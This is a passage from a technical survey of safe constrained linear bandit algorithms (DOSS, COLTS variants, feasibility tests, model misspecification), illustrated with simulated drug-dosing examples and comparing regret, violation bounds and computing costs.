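Chen and colleagues make the fullest case for soft enforcement. They note that harm usually rises smoothly with the size of the violation, and that engineers build wide safety factors into their components. Gangrade and colleagues add that the limit itself is often only an estimate, so it makes little sense to enforce it more precisely than anyone knows it.

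The tolerance result applies directly when a limit already includes a safety factor. Suppose harm begins at 0.5 and the clinic sets the limit at 0.45. Then only excesses above 0.05 do harm, and their sum is of order log² T. However, the lower limit reduces the best permitted dose to (1, 0.45), so every patient loses 0.1 units of benefit. Safety factors also cover other errors, such as a faulty measurement or an unusually sensitive patient, and a learner that routinely uses up the factor leaves less protection against those.

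Chen and colleagues also argue that the limit applies to an average. Even a safe dose harms some patients, so a slightly higher average should add only a few more cases. This argument is less convincing for rare, severe outcomes. Suppose the noise in the simulation reflects real differences between patients, and a side effect of 1 is dangerous. At the limit of 0.5, about 5.7% of patients would reach that level. With an average excess of 0.08, about 9.2% would, an increase of more than half.

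For some limits, any excess does serious damage. DOSS is unsuitable for these because it exceeds a binding limit in almost every round. It is less of a problem when serious damage begins only at a distance ε above the stated limit, since the number of patients who pass that point is of order log² T/ε².

In medicine, I think the most serious objection is that the harm is unevenly distributed. The first patients get side effects far above the acceptable level, and later patients benefit from what the clinic learns. A small average over 10,000 patients does not compensate the first 70. The objection is much weaker when the same party bears all the excesses, as when a company overloads its own servers.

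Soft guarantees also rely on the limit staying the same from round to round. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) shows what can happen when it changes. Suppose the measured excess at dose x is x − 1/2 plus or minus 0.3, each with probability 1/2.

- If the variation is measurement error, the right dose is 1/2 for everyone.
- If the variation is real, any dose above 0.2 exceeds the limit for at least half of the patients.

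The data look the same in both cases. If the benefit equals the dose, every method has an expected regret of at least 0.1T in the first case or an expected violation of at least 0.1T in the second, which is 1,000 after 10,000 patients. If the noise is known to follow a particular bell curve, a method can eventually tell such cases apart, but so slowly that the larger of the regret and the violation still grows almost in proportion to T. The data therefore can't settle whether to limit the average side effect or each patient's own.

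### Unrelated treatments

Doubly optimistic play was first developed for problems simpler than the linear one. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) studies K unrelated treatments, each with an unknown average benefit and an unknown average risk. Its basic method picks treatments by the same rule DOSS uses to pick doses.

After n uses of a treatment, the clinic knows the treatment's risk to within about √(log T/n). If the risk is g above the limit, the clinic therefore drops the treatment after about log T/g² uses. The same holds for a safe treatment whose benefit is g below the best. If a treatment is both unsafe and inferior, the larger gap determines how soon the clinic stops using it. Both the regret and the number of times the clinic uses any unsafe treatment are thus of order log T. The paper's lower bound shows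 that no method with consistently low regret can improve on this rate. For treatments that are both unsafe and inferior, the upper and lower bounds may differ by a factor of up to two.

Counting unsafe uses is a stricter test than S_T, because a tiny excess counts as much as a large one. An algorithm can pass this test when it chooses from a finite set of treatments with a fixed gap, but DOSS can't pass it on a polytope.

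Methods that only control the average risk of a random choice do much worse on this measure. In one simulation with four treatments and 50,000 rounds, the doubly optimistic method used the unsafe treatment about 550 times. Two methods designed for mixtures, including the optimistic-pessimistic method of Pacchiano and colleagues, used it at least 8,000 times, even though the best policy was to give a single safe treatment.

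Randomising the safety test can also make regret grow in proportion to T. One such test draws a plausible risk for each treatment and keeps the treatments whose draws are within the limit. If the best treatment's risk is exactly at the limit, a constant share of the draws will exclude it, however much data the clinic has. Chen and colleagues instead use a low quantile of the plausible risks, which rarely excludes the best treatment. This version, combined with Thompson sampling for the benefit, had the lowest regret in their simulations.

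They also ran simulations based on real data from a dose-finding trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis.

| Dose (mg) | Response rate | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 16.0% |
| 25 | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| 75 | 46.9% | 18.4% |
| 150 | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| 300 | 53.7% | 29.3% |

With a limit of 21% on infections, 75 mg is the best safe dose, and the 25 mg and 300 mg doses are unsafe by a clear margin. The main term of the bound on unsafe uses is about 81 log T, or roughly 880 patients out of 50,000. With a limit of 19%, the 150 mg dose becomes unsafe by only 1.9 percentage points, and the main term rises to about 1,500 log T, or roughly 16,000 patients. With a limit of 20%, Chen and colleagues expect that it would take about 100,000 patients to bring use of the 150 mg dose below a third. Because an unsafe dose this close to the limit is practically impossible to detect, they prefer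 a score that weights each violation by its size.

*Constrained learning in the bandit setting* (Chen, 2024) extends doubly optimistic play to generalised linear models, in which the average outcome can be a curved function of a weighted sum of the doses. Regret is logarithmic, as in the linear case, but the violations can still grow like √T.

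## Can these algorithms be run at realistic size?

DOSS needs no known safe action, but Gangrade and colleagues ran only an approximate version of it, even for the two-drug example. The obstacle is finding the dose with the highest index, which can take far longer than updating an estimate after each patient. An update takes on the order of d² operations, which is fast even for hundreds of drugs.

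### Where the computing time goes

Optimistic methods maximise the index ⟨θ̂_{t−1}, x⟩ + r_t ℓ_t(x). This function is convex, so it can have many separate peaks. Suppose x is the departure from a standard dose, between −1 and 1, with an estimated benefit of 0.1x and an uncertainty of |x|. The index is 0.9 at −1, falls to 0 in the middle and rises to 1.1 at 1. A solver that starts at −0.5 and always moves uphill stops at −1 and misses the better peak. With 20 such drugs, each of more than a million corners could be a peak. The problem can therefore be NP-hard even if the clinic knows every limit, as Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2023), in *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits*, point out. (For an NP-hard problem, no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.)

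Hard enforcement adds one cone constraint for each unknown limit. Solvers can handle these, but Gangrade and Saligrama say they often take ten times as long as with linear constraints. The problem also gets harder to solve over time, because a good learner collects most of its data near one action, which makes ℓ_t weight some directions much more heavily than others. They estimate that the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows at least like t^(1/4), which is about 15 after 50,000 rounds.

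Methods that choose a probability distribution over actions, such as OPLB, seem to require an even larger search. Afsharrad and colleagues simplify the search by using the fact that benefits and side effects are linear in the dose, so only the average dose matters. The clinic can search for the best average dose and then find a distribution over permitted doses that has that average. If the permitted doses form several separate convex regions, a single convex programme can describe all their mixtures, and its solution includes the probability of using each region. The bonus in the index still makes the objective non-convex, so their full method changes the selection rule so that every step is a convex programme.

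For DOSS, the set of candidate doses isn't convex either, and Gangrade and Saligrama describe action selection as NP-hard for all earlier soft-enforcement methods.

### Replacing ellipsoids with diamonds

Gangrade and colleagues make DOSS computable by changing the shape of the confidence sets, an idea they take from Dani, Hayes and Kakade. The L1 length of a vector, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In place of the ellipsoid around an estimate â_{t−1}, they use all vectors ã with

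‖V_{t−1}^(1/2)(ã − â_{t−1})‖₁ ≤ √d r_t.

In two dimensions this set is a diamond, possibly stretched, and in d dimensions it has 2d corners. It contains the ellipsoid, because the L1 length of a vector is at most √d times its ordinary length, so the confidence guarantee still holds. The paper states this inclusion backwards.

For a fixed dose, the predicted benefit is linear in θ̃, so its highest value over the diamond is at a corner. Likewise, the lowest plausible value of each side effect is at a corner of that limit's diamond. The clinic can therefore

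1. pick one corner for the benefit vector and one for each of the U unknown limits;
2. solve the resulting linear programme;
3. repeat for every combination of corners and give the dose with the highest value.

This takes (2d)^(U+1) programmes. The two-drug example needs 16. With exact estimates and discs of radius 0.2, the best of them gives the dose (1, 0.783), while exact DOSS gives (1, 0.750). With 10 drugs and 5 unknown limits, the clinic must solve 64 million programmes for each patient.

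The pessimistic set avoids this problem because a dose is certainly safe if it passes the test at every corner of every diamond, so the clinic can put all 2dU tests into one programme. With 10 drugs and 5 limits, that is only 100 linear constraints. With the optimistic set, a dose has to pass at only one corner per limit, but the clinic doesn't know which corners to use, so it has to try every combination.

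The diamond's corners are up to √d times as far from the estimate as the ellipsoid's edge, so the noise scale grows by a factor of up to √d. This raises the bound on S_T from order d√T to order d^(3/2)√T, and the gap-dependent bound on E_T from order d² log² T/Γ to order d³ log² T/Γ.

### One random draw and one linear programme

Gangrade and Saligrama's Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling (COLTS) avoids searching over confidence sets. In each round, the clinic draws a random vector ζ and shifts all its estimates:

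θ̃ = θ̂_{t−1} + r_t V_{t−1}^(−1/2) ζ,
ã_i = â_{i,t−1} − r_t V_{t−1}^(−1/2) ζ for every unknown limit i.

Unlike Safe-LTS, COLTS samples the limits as well as the benefits. It then solves the ordinary linear programme with the sampled values in place of the true ones, so all its constraints are linear if the known limits are.

In the two-drug example, suppose the estimates are exact and r_t V_{t−1}^(−1/2) is 0.1 times the identity matrix. Four possible draws give the following doses.

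| ζ | Sampled benefits | Sampled side effects | Dose | True benefit | True side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 2.1) | (−0.1, 0.9) | (1, 0.667) | 2.33 | 0.667 |
| (1, −1) | (1.1, 1.9) | (−0.1, 1.1) | (1, 0.545) | 2.09 | 0.545 |
| (−1, 1) | (0.9, 2.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (1, 0.444) | 1.89 | 0.444 |
| (−1, −1) | (0.9, 1.9) | (0.1, 1.1) | (1, 0.364) | 1.73 | 0.364 |

The first two draws make x* = (1, 1/2) look safe and at least as good as it really is, while the other two make it look unsafe.

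### Why one vector shifts every estimate

Gangrade and Saligrama call this design coupled noise. It works because a single condition on ζ makes a draw favourable in every respect. The condition is

⟨ζ, V_{t−1}^(−1/2) x*⟩ ≥ ℓ_t(x*).

When the confidence event holds, the estimated benefit of x* is at most r_t ℓ_t(x*) too low. The shift adds at least that much, so the sampled benefit is at least the true benefit. Each estimated side effect is at most r_t ℓ_t(x*) too high, and the same shift subtracts at least that much, so x* satisfies every sampled limit. If ζ is uniform on a sphere of radius √(3d), the condition holds with probability at least 28% in any dimension.

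After a favourable draw, the sampled benefit of the programme's solution x_t is at least the true benefit of x*. The solution's true benefit is within (1 + √(3d)) r_t ℓ_t(x_t) of its sampled benefit, so the loss is at most that amount. This bound is (1 + √(3d))/2 times the noise scale ρ_t(x_t), which gives COLTS its extra factor of √d.

If the clinic instead samples each estimate independently, it needs all U + 1 draws to be favorable at once. When every limit is active at x* and every estimate is as wrong as the confidence set allows, the chances of this are roughly as follows.

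| Unknown limits | Coupled noise | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 8% |
| 5 | 28% | 0.05% |
| 9 | 28% | 0.0003% |

This is the worst case. With exact estimates, each independent draw is favourable half the time, so the chance with nine active limits is about 0.1%. Limits with plenty of slack at x* hardly affect this chance, but it still falls exponentially with the number of active limits, and bounds based on it become useless.

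### With a known safe action

A COLTS dose can be unsafe, as in the first two rows of the table of draws. S-COLTS therefore scales the dose back towards a known safe action until it passes the pessimistic test. The cone constraints affect only the scaling factor, a single number that is easy to compute. With a confidence radius that matches the table, S-COLTS changes (1, 0.667) to (0.635, 0.424) and leaves (1, 0.364) unchanged.

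If the confidence sets contain the true parameters, the algorithm never violates the constraints, whatever distribution the clinic uses for ζ. The regret is of order d^(3/2)√T · (1 + (reward gap)/M), where the factor in parentheses comes from the safety requirement, up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T.

Most draws may be unfavourable, so the proof compares each round with the most recent round in which the chosen dose lost no more than its noise bound. That earlier dose may break the newly sampled limits, so the proof scales it towards the safe action to make it fit. Favourable draws are frequent enough that the comparison usually goes back only a few rounds. However, the argument is loose and multiplies the main sum by several hundred.

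S-COLTS can also start slowly. Unless the clinic already knows the safe action's side effects, it must repeat that action until it has estimated the margin M and the sampled limits reliably allow the action. With two drugs, M = 0.1 and a confidence radius of 7, this could take about 525,000 patients. If the safe action is a dose of zero, the clinic knows it has no side effects and can skip this phase.

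### Without a known safe action

E-COLTS gives the sampled dose without scaling it back. It assumes that some dose satisfies every unknown limit with slack, but the clinic doesn't have to know which one. The sampled limits could still contradict each other and leave no permitted dose. To guard against this, E-COLTS regularly tries a fixed set of well-spread doses, and it falls back on them if this happens anyway.

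Both E_T and S_T are of order d^(3/2)√T, but the regret bound also contains the lowest price of safety of any action, which is 3 in the two-drug example. For S-COLTS the value is 14 if it starts from (0.45, 0.45), while E-COLTS achieves 3 without knowing any safe action. There is also a one-off term of order d³/M⁴, which can be very large when M is small.

The forced exploration also requires many doses. With 9 drugs, 9 unknown limits, 50,000 patients and δ = 10%, the paper's formula gives up to about 23,500 exploratory doses, or about 43,000 with the larger radius that the 2011 proof supports. Gangrade and Saligrama expect the clinic could skip most of these in practice, because sampling already explores, but they can't prove it. The abstract of the published conference version names only S-COLTS and R-COLTS as the main variants.

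R-COLTS replaces exploration with repeated draws. In each round it samples many vectors ζ, solves a programme for each, and plays the solution with the highest sampled benefit. With δ = 1%, it uses 94 draws in round 10,000 and 130 in round 1,000,000. With that many draws, at least one is almost certain to be favourable, which makes the highest sampled benefit at least the true optimum. The simple proof for DOSS then applies with a larger noise scale, and both sums are of order d^(3/2)√T. R-COLTS assumes only that S isn't empty.

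Taking the best of many draws has much the same effect as the low risk quantiles that Chen and colleagues use for unrelated treatments, but it also works with infinitely many possible doses.

### What each method costs

The table omits logarithmic factors from the bounds. "Price" means the price of safety for the known safe action. A cone programme is a linear programme with added cone constraints.

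| Method | Assumption | Regret E_T | Violation S_T | Work in round t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic-pessimistic, exact | known safe action | price × d√T | 0 | NP-hard |
| Optimistic-pessimistic, relaxed | known safe action | price × d^(3/2)√T | 0 | 2d cone programmes |
| Safe-LTS | known safe action | price × d^(3/2)√T | 0 | 1 cone programme |
| S-COLTS | known safe action | price × d^(3/2)√T | 0 | 1 linear programme |
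| DOSS, exact | S not empty | d√T | d√T | NP-hard |
| DOSS, relaxed | S not empty | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | (2d)^(U+1) linear programmes |
| E-COLTS | some action has slack | lowest price × d^(3/2)√T + d³/M⁴ | d^(3/2)√T | 1 linear programme |
| R-COLTS | S not empty | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | about log t linear programmes |

Every known efficient method for linear bandits has the extra √d factor in its regret bound, even when there are no unknown constraints. DOSS also has a log² T regret bound on polytopes, and Gangrade and Saligrama leave open whether E-COLTS or R-COLTS can match it.

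### Running times with nine drugs

Gangrade and Saligrama tested the methods on a problem with 9 drugs and 9 unknown limits. About 60% of the side-effect coefficients are nonzero. Each dose lies between 0 and 1/3, every limit is 0.27, and all drugs are equally beneficial per unit. They ran each method 100 times for 50,000 rounds.

In the hard-enforcement comparison, S-COLTS and Safe-LTS both started from a dose of zero. Neither broke a limit in any run, although the permitted failure probability was 10%. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret.

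| | S-COLTS | Safe-LTS |
|---|---|---|
| Total time for 100 runs on a laptop | 18.70 minutes | 96.66 minutes |
| Time per round | 0.22 ms | 1.16 ms |

A difference of one millisecond per patient would not matter in a clinic, but it could matter in a system that makes thousands of decisions per second. A better implementation of Safe-LTS might shrink the gap, because all nine cone constraints contain the same length, r_t ℓ_t(x). Adding one variable, constrained to be at least this length, turns the nine cone constraints into linear ones and leaves a single cone constraint. Gangrade and Saligrama suggest a similar shortcut but time the version with nine cone constraints.

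The saving is much larger for soft enforcement. The diamond version of DOSS would need 18^10, or about 3.6 trillion, linear programmes per round. At 0.22 ms each, these would take about 25 years per patient, while R-COLTS with its full 94 draws would take about 21 ms in round 10,000. Gangrade and Saligrama didn't run DOSS on this problem, so there is no direct comparison of regret or violations.

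The experiments tested R-COLTS with zero, one and two extra draws per round. With no extra draws, the median regret was about 600, or 0.012 per patient. The violations were roughly 3,300, an average of 0.066 per patient, or 24% of the limit. Some of the low regret therefore comes from overdosing. One extra draw lowered the regret considerably and raised the violations slightly, and a second had less effect.

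These tests relax several of the theory's requirements. A dose of zero always satisfies the sampled limits here, so the researchers dropped the slow start of S-COLTS and the forced exploration of E-COLTS. They also used far fewer draws than the theorem for R-COLTS requires. They set the length of the noise ζ to 0.5, compared with about 5.2 in the proofs, after short pilot runs showed that nearly all draws were already good enough at 0.5. Smaller noise often lowers regret, but they cite a 2020 analysis by Hamidi and Bayati as a warning that it doesn't always work.

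### Tests of independent noise

On the same nine-drug problem, independent noise roughly tripled the regret and cut the violations by about a third. Gangrade and Saligrama compare its effect to that of coupled noise with a smaller radius.

A second test used two drugs and between 10 and 1,000 unknown limits, arranged so that the safe doses form a regular polygon. The researchers measured how often

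- x* satisfied the sampled limits and looked at least as good as it is;
- the chosen dose lost no more than its noise bound;
- the best sampled benefit was at least the true optimum.

With coupled noise, all three rates stayed stable as the number of limits grew. With independent noise, the first rate fell exponentially and the second fell more slowly, roughly as the number of limits to the power −1.3 for up to 100 limits. The third was lower than with coupled noise but was also stable. Independent noise may therefore work better than the worst-case calculation suggests, since some other dose can look good even when x* looks unsafe. No one has proved this, and coupled noise did at least as well on all three rates.

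### Data as the tighter limit

Standard solvers handle linear programmes with thousands of variables, so computing time alone shouldn't prevent S-COLTS or R-COLTS from running on problems much larger than nine drugs, but the amount of data needed may. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound d^(3/2)√T is smaller than T only when T exceeds d³, so with 100 drugs the guarantee isn't useful until a million patients have been treated. For exact DOSS the corresponding figure is d², or 10,000 patients, so the extra factor of √d that comes with faster computation can multiply the data requirement by d. These are worst-case bounds, and the nine-drug results were much better than the theory, but no runs of COLTS with 100 drugs have been published to show whether this continues.

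### Later work

S-COLTS still needs to be given a safe action. *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find one from noisy measurements. The learner looks for an action whose safety margin is close to the largest possible, or detects that no action satisfies all the limits. A clinic could run this search before switching to S-COLTS, although the search itself may involve giving patients unsafe doses.

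A quantum version of S-COLTS by Zhang and colleagues, from November 2026, is for readings generated by a reversible quantum circuit. The learner can query the circuit without collapsing each result to a single noisy sample, so regret grows only polylogarithmically with the number of queries, with no violations. The √T lower bound still applies to ordinary measured readings, such as those from patients.

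## What do the guarantees assume, and what happens when an assumption fails?

Most of the errors discussed so far shrink as the clinic treats more patients, but only if the model behind the confidence sets is right. Some errors caused by a wrong model don't shrink at all.

### No known safe action

Hard methods need a known safe action, while soft methods such as DOSS only need one to exist. A clinic with new drugs may not know a safe dose, or even whether there is one. A dose's safety margin is its slack in its tightest limit, and M_max is the largest margin of any permitted dose. If M_max is negative, every permitted dose breaks some limit. In the two-drug example, M_max is 1/2 because the first drug has no side effect.

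Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, give a test for the sign of M_max, called EOGT (Ellipsoidal Optimistic-Greedy Test). In each round, the clinic

1. finds the dose and the plausible matrix that together have the largest predicted margin;
2. notes which limit is tightest for that dose under that matrix;
3. gives the dose and adds the measured slack in that limit to a running total.

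The clinic stops once the total is far enough from zero, and concludes that a safe dose exists if the total is positive.

If a safe dose exists, optimism makes the predicted margin at least M_max, so the true slack in the noted limit is at least M_max − ρ_t, where ρ_t is the noise scale. If none exists, the dose breaks some limit by at least |M_max|, and the true slack in the noted limit is at most −|M_max| + ρ_t. The total therefore drifts away from zero by |M_max| per patient, while the noise scales sum to only about d√t. The drift exceeds that sum after roughly d²/M_max² patients, and this count grows only logarithmically with the number of limits.

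Some dependence on d is unavoidable, because if only one of d unrelated treatments is safe, any reliable test requires searching among them for it. Gangrade and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d/M_max².

In simulations with two limits, 2 to 10 dimensions and noise of width 0.1, the test gave the right answer in every run. A variant stopped as soon as the average of the doses given so far passed the pessimistic test. When a safe dose existed, this variant took less than a tenth as many rounds. The theory doesn't explain this speedup. The variant also gives the clinic a certified dose, which the running total alone doesn't provide.

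FAST, the search method that Gangrade and colleagues published in 2025, shifts all the estimated limits with one random vector, much as COLTS does, and gives the dose with the largest margin under the shifted limits. After about d³/(ε²M_max²) rounds, it either detects that no dose is safe or returns a dose whose margin is at least (1 − ε)M_max. The violations during the search add up to about d³/|M_max|.

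This quantifies the work that hard-enforcement papers usually leave out. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then for 10 drugs, M_max = 0.1 and ε = 1/2, the search takes about 400,000 patients, with total violations of about 10,000. A hard method can then take over with essentially no further violations. R-COLTS, Gangrade and Saligrama's method that needs no safe action, has a violation bound of about 20,000 for the same number of patients, and the bound keeps growing after that. Searching first therefore looks better for very long runs and much worse for short ones.

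### A safe action with too little margin

Sometimes the clinic knows a safe treatment, but its margin M is so small that the regret bounds are useless. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses the small margin to find a larger one. The paper's model has episodes of several steps, but with one step per episode it reduces to a random choice among unrelated treatments, with a limit on the average side effect of that choice.

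Zuo and Stradi's algorithm looks for the choice that could plausibly have the largest margin, and mixes it with the known treatment just enough to stay within the limit. It finds a choice with a margin of at least M_max/2 in about 1/(M × M_max) episodes, with no violations. If M = 0.01 and M_max = 0.5, that is about 200 episodes, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. The factor multiplying √T in the later regret then falls from 100 to between 2 and 4. They also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, M and M_max, except in the logarithms.

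Mixing a safe treatment with an untested one also requires a bound on how bad the untested one can be. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) identifies this bound and a known margin as the two assumptions that zero-violation results generally rely on. In the earlier example, if side effects could reach 100 instead of 1, the probability of choosing the untested treatment would fall from 0.375 to 0.003.

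### Finding the best safe treatment

Some trials are run only to recommend a treatment. For these, *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) introduces BESIDE (Best Safe Arm Identification), which chooses from a finite list of treatments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the treatment it returns is at most ε worse than the best safe one and exceeds no safety limit by more than ε.

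BESIDE works in phases and halves its target error each time. In each phase, it first spreads its measurements to learn about side effects, then compares the benefits of the remaining candidates with that of a treatment it can already certify as safe. It can rule out a candidate for excessive side effects or for lower benefit, so it needs to show only whichever is easier.

| Treatment | Benefit | Side effect | Easiest thing to show | Readings, roughly |
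|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | safe by 0.30 | 11 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.90 | unsafe by 0.40 | 6 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.51 | worse by 0.60 | 3 |

The last column is one over the square of the difference, ignoring constant factors. It would take about 10,000 readings to show that B is worse than A, and about as many to show that C is unsafe.

In the worst case, BESIDE needs on the order of d²/ε² measurements. This matches the lower bound for finding the best treatment without safety limits, so the limits don't make the worst case harder. But the clinic does have to measure both benefit and safety. Camilleri and colleagues construct a problem in which a method that measures only to compare benefits needs on the order of 1/ε³ measurements, while BESIDE needs about 1/ε². In simulations with up to 100 treatments, BESIDE used as little as half the data of a method that first determines which treatments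 are safe and then looks for the best.

The recommended treatment may be slightly unsafe, so a clinic that can't accept this should lower the limit by ε first. BESIDE also doesn't protect the patients in the trial. The method in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* does, but it has to start from doses already known to be safe.

The three tasks need very different amounts of data. The sample sizes below are for 10 drugs and M_max = 0.2, and they again leave out constants and logarithms.

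| Task | Order of sample size | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| decide whether any dose is safe | d²/M_max² | 2,500 |
| find a dose with half the largest margin | 4d³/M_max² | 100,000 |
| find a dose within 0.02 of the best and of every limit | d²/0.02² | 250,000 |

The constants are large (in the hundreds for the proven bound on the first task), so only the comparison is informative. Deciding whether any dose is safe takes fewer trials than finding the best dose, because it depends on the safest dose, whereas the best dose usually lies exactly on a limit.

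### Limits on the average

At a corner defined by an unknown limit, the average side effect equals the limit. If individual outcomes vary symmetrically around the average, half of the patients exceed the limit. S_T is still zero because it counts only averages.

A clinic that wants to limit each outcome has to leave room for the variation. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with width σ, it exceeds u with probability at most exp(−u²/(2σ²)). Setting this equal to δ gives an extra margin of

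u = σ√(2 ln(1/δ)).

The simulation of DOSS used σ = 0.316. With δ = 1%, the extra margin is about 0.96, almost twice the side-effect limit of 0.5, so no dose in that example could meet the stricter requirement. Even with an average side effect of zero, 5.7% of outcomes would be above 0.5.

Dragazis and Pacchiano avoid this problem by assuming that the variation grows with the dose. In their model, a patient who gets dose x has a side effect of g(x)(c + noise). Here g is a known increasing curve with g(0) = 0, and the clinic learns how c depends on the patient's characteristics. A dose is acceptable if

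g(x)(c + σ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ α.

The clinic replaces c with its highest plausible value and otherwise proceeds like the earlier hard methods. With g(x) = x, σ = 0.316 and α = 0.5, the requirement restricts the dose for a patient with c = 1 as follows.

| Requirement | Largest dose |
|---|---|
| average within the limit | 0.50 |
| outcome within the limit with probability 90% | 0.30 |
| outcome within the limit with probability 99% | 0.26 |
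| outcome within the limit with probability 99.9999% | 0.19 |

The guarantee applies to each patient separately, so with δ = 1%, about 100 patients in 10,000 could still exceed the limit. The last row gives a 99% chance that none of 10,000 similar patients exceeds it. The formula is cautious because it covers every sub-Gaussian distribution. If the noise follows a bell curve, the true risk in the third row is only about 0.1%.

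Regret is of order d√T and doesn't depend on δ, partly because the benchmark has to meet the same requirement as the learner. The benefit that patients lose when the largest dose falls from 0.50 to 0.26 therefore doesn't count as regret.

In simulations, 0.02% of outcomes exceeded the limit, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limits only the average. (That method's rate was below 50% presumably because many simulated patients could take the full dose and stay well below the limit.) The large difference is convincing for this model, but the model covers only a single dose with a known response curve, and it isn't clear how to extend the result to mixtures of drugs.

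Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested the algorithm on battery data, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the side effect. They first fitted a linear model to part of the data and then treated that model as the true relationship, so the test can't show how the algorithm performs when the true relationship isn't linear.

### Noise of unknown size

The main part of the confidence radius is proportional to the noise width, which the standard algorithms take as an input and do not check. Suppose a clinic certifies a dose if its estimated side effect is at least three standard errors below the limit. A dose that barely passes is unsafe only if the estimate is too low by more than this margin, and an error that large has a probability of about 0.1%. If the noise width is twice the assumed value, the margin is only 1.5 true standard errors, and the probability is about 7%. At three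 times the assumed value, it is 16%.

More data makes the typical excess smaller but doesn't reduce these probabilities, because the assumed error and the true error shrink at the same rate.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. We can estimate the noise level from the spread of the readings around their fitted values, and Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest using an upper confidence estimate. If readings always lie between 0 and 1, setting the noise level to 1/2 is enough whatever their distribution.

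### Side effects that aren't linear

Suppose the true side effect of a dose x is x² and the limit is 0.25, so doses up to 0.5 are safe. The clinic has given 1,000 patients the existing dose of 0.25, and its readings are so precise that the confidence set has negligible width. Each reading is 0.0625, so a line through the origin with a slope of 0.25 fits them all perfectly. The line predicts a side effect of 0.25 at a dose of 1, which is just within the limit, but the true side effect at that dose is 1, four times the limit.

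The clinic could not have detected this from its data, since all of them came from one dose. Once it gives higher doses, the new readings raise the slope of the line. If it keeps giving the largest dose that the line allows, about 180 patients get a side effect more than 20% above the limit, and the total violation approaches 47. The dose eventually settles at 0.5, because the line only has to be right at the final dose. But a longer period of caution makes the damage worse. The total violation is proportional to the number of patients who got the low dose first, because later readings have to outweigh the misleading data from those patients.

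If the curve bends the other way, so that each additional unit adds less to the side effect, the line overestimates the side effects of higher doses, and the clinic is safe but too cautious. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) gives the general condition for systems whose state changes over time. Even if the true model lies outside the set of plausible models, the agent stays safe as long as the worst case among those models is at least as bad as the truth.

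A clinic can enforce this condition if it knows how wrong the linear model can be. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists several papers on linear bandits that assume a bound b on the model error for every action. They deal with errors in the reward, but the same least-squares argument works for side effects. The model errors in t readings can shift the predicted side effect of x by at most b√t ℓ_t(x), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The pessimistic test therefore becomes

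estimate + (r_t + b√t) ℓ_t(x) + b ≤ α.

For doses the clinic gives constantly, ℓ_t is about 1/√t, and the correction stays near 2b. In directions with little data, the correction keeps growing. With b = 0.01, the extra radius is 1 after 10,000 patients and 10 after a million. The original radius in the two-drug case is about 7 after a million patients. The regret bound gains a term of order bT√d, up to logarithms, so the average loss per patient no longer falls to zero.

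### Replacing the line with a flexible curve

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which replaces the linear model with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs usually have similar outputs. A reading at one dose therefore gives information about similar doses but little about distant ones. SafeOpt starts from a few safe doses and gives only doses it can certify as safe. Among these, it measures the ones that might be best or might let it certify new doses. In the example above, it wouldn't jump from 0.25 to 1 unless the clinic had assumed that side effects change very gradually.

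*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies the same idea to systems with non-linear dynamics. Its learner keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic set and samples inside the pessimistic set wherever the uncertainty is at least ε. The tolerance ε is necessary because finitely many noisy readings can't determine a continuous function exactly.

The agent still has to assume a degree of smoothness. If side effects rise faster than this allows, the certified set can again include unsafe doses. Local exploration also can't reach a safe region that lies beyond a range of unsafe doses.

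*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) generalises further and lets the clinic choose any class of possible side-effect functions. The clinic keeps the functions consistent with the data and defines the optimistic and pessimistic sets as before. The eluder dimension of the class replaces d. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action could still reveal something the earlier ones left open. For linear functions, it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

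Safe learning is sometimes impossible. Sridharan and Yoo prove that regret must grow at least linearly in T if trying the actions known to be safe gives too little information about the better ones, as when the actions are unrelated treatments at fixed doses.

All the positive results require the true function to belong to the chosen class. The clinic can make this more likely by choosing a larger class, but it will then learn more slowly.

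### Limits that change

The confidence set weights old and new readings equally, so its estimate adjusts slowly when the side effect changes. In the one-drug example, the side effect is 0.5 per unit and the limit is 0.25. If a new batch has a side effect of 0.6 per unit after 10,000 patients have received doses near 0.5, the next patients get a side effect of 0.30, which is above the limit. After 1,000 more patients, the estimate has risen only to about 0.51 per unit, and the side effect is still 0.295. After another 9,000, the side effect is about 0.27.

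Using only recent readings would speed up the correction. But the confidence set would never shrink below the width those readings allow, so a cautious clinic would always have to stay some distance from the limit.

As Aggarwal recounts, Hamoud and colleagues (2025) achieve zero violations for slowly changing limits if the learner sees the limits exactly and some action satisfies them with slack. Other methods allow the limits to change arbitrarily and, without noise, achieve regret of order √T and total violations of order √T log T. But Aggarwal proves that regret and S_T can't both be small when the limits change arbitrarily and the learner's readings of them are noisy.

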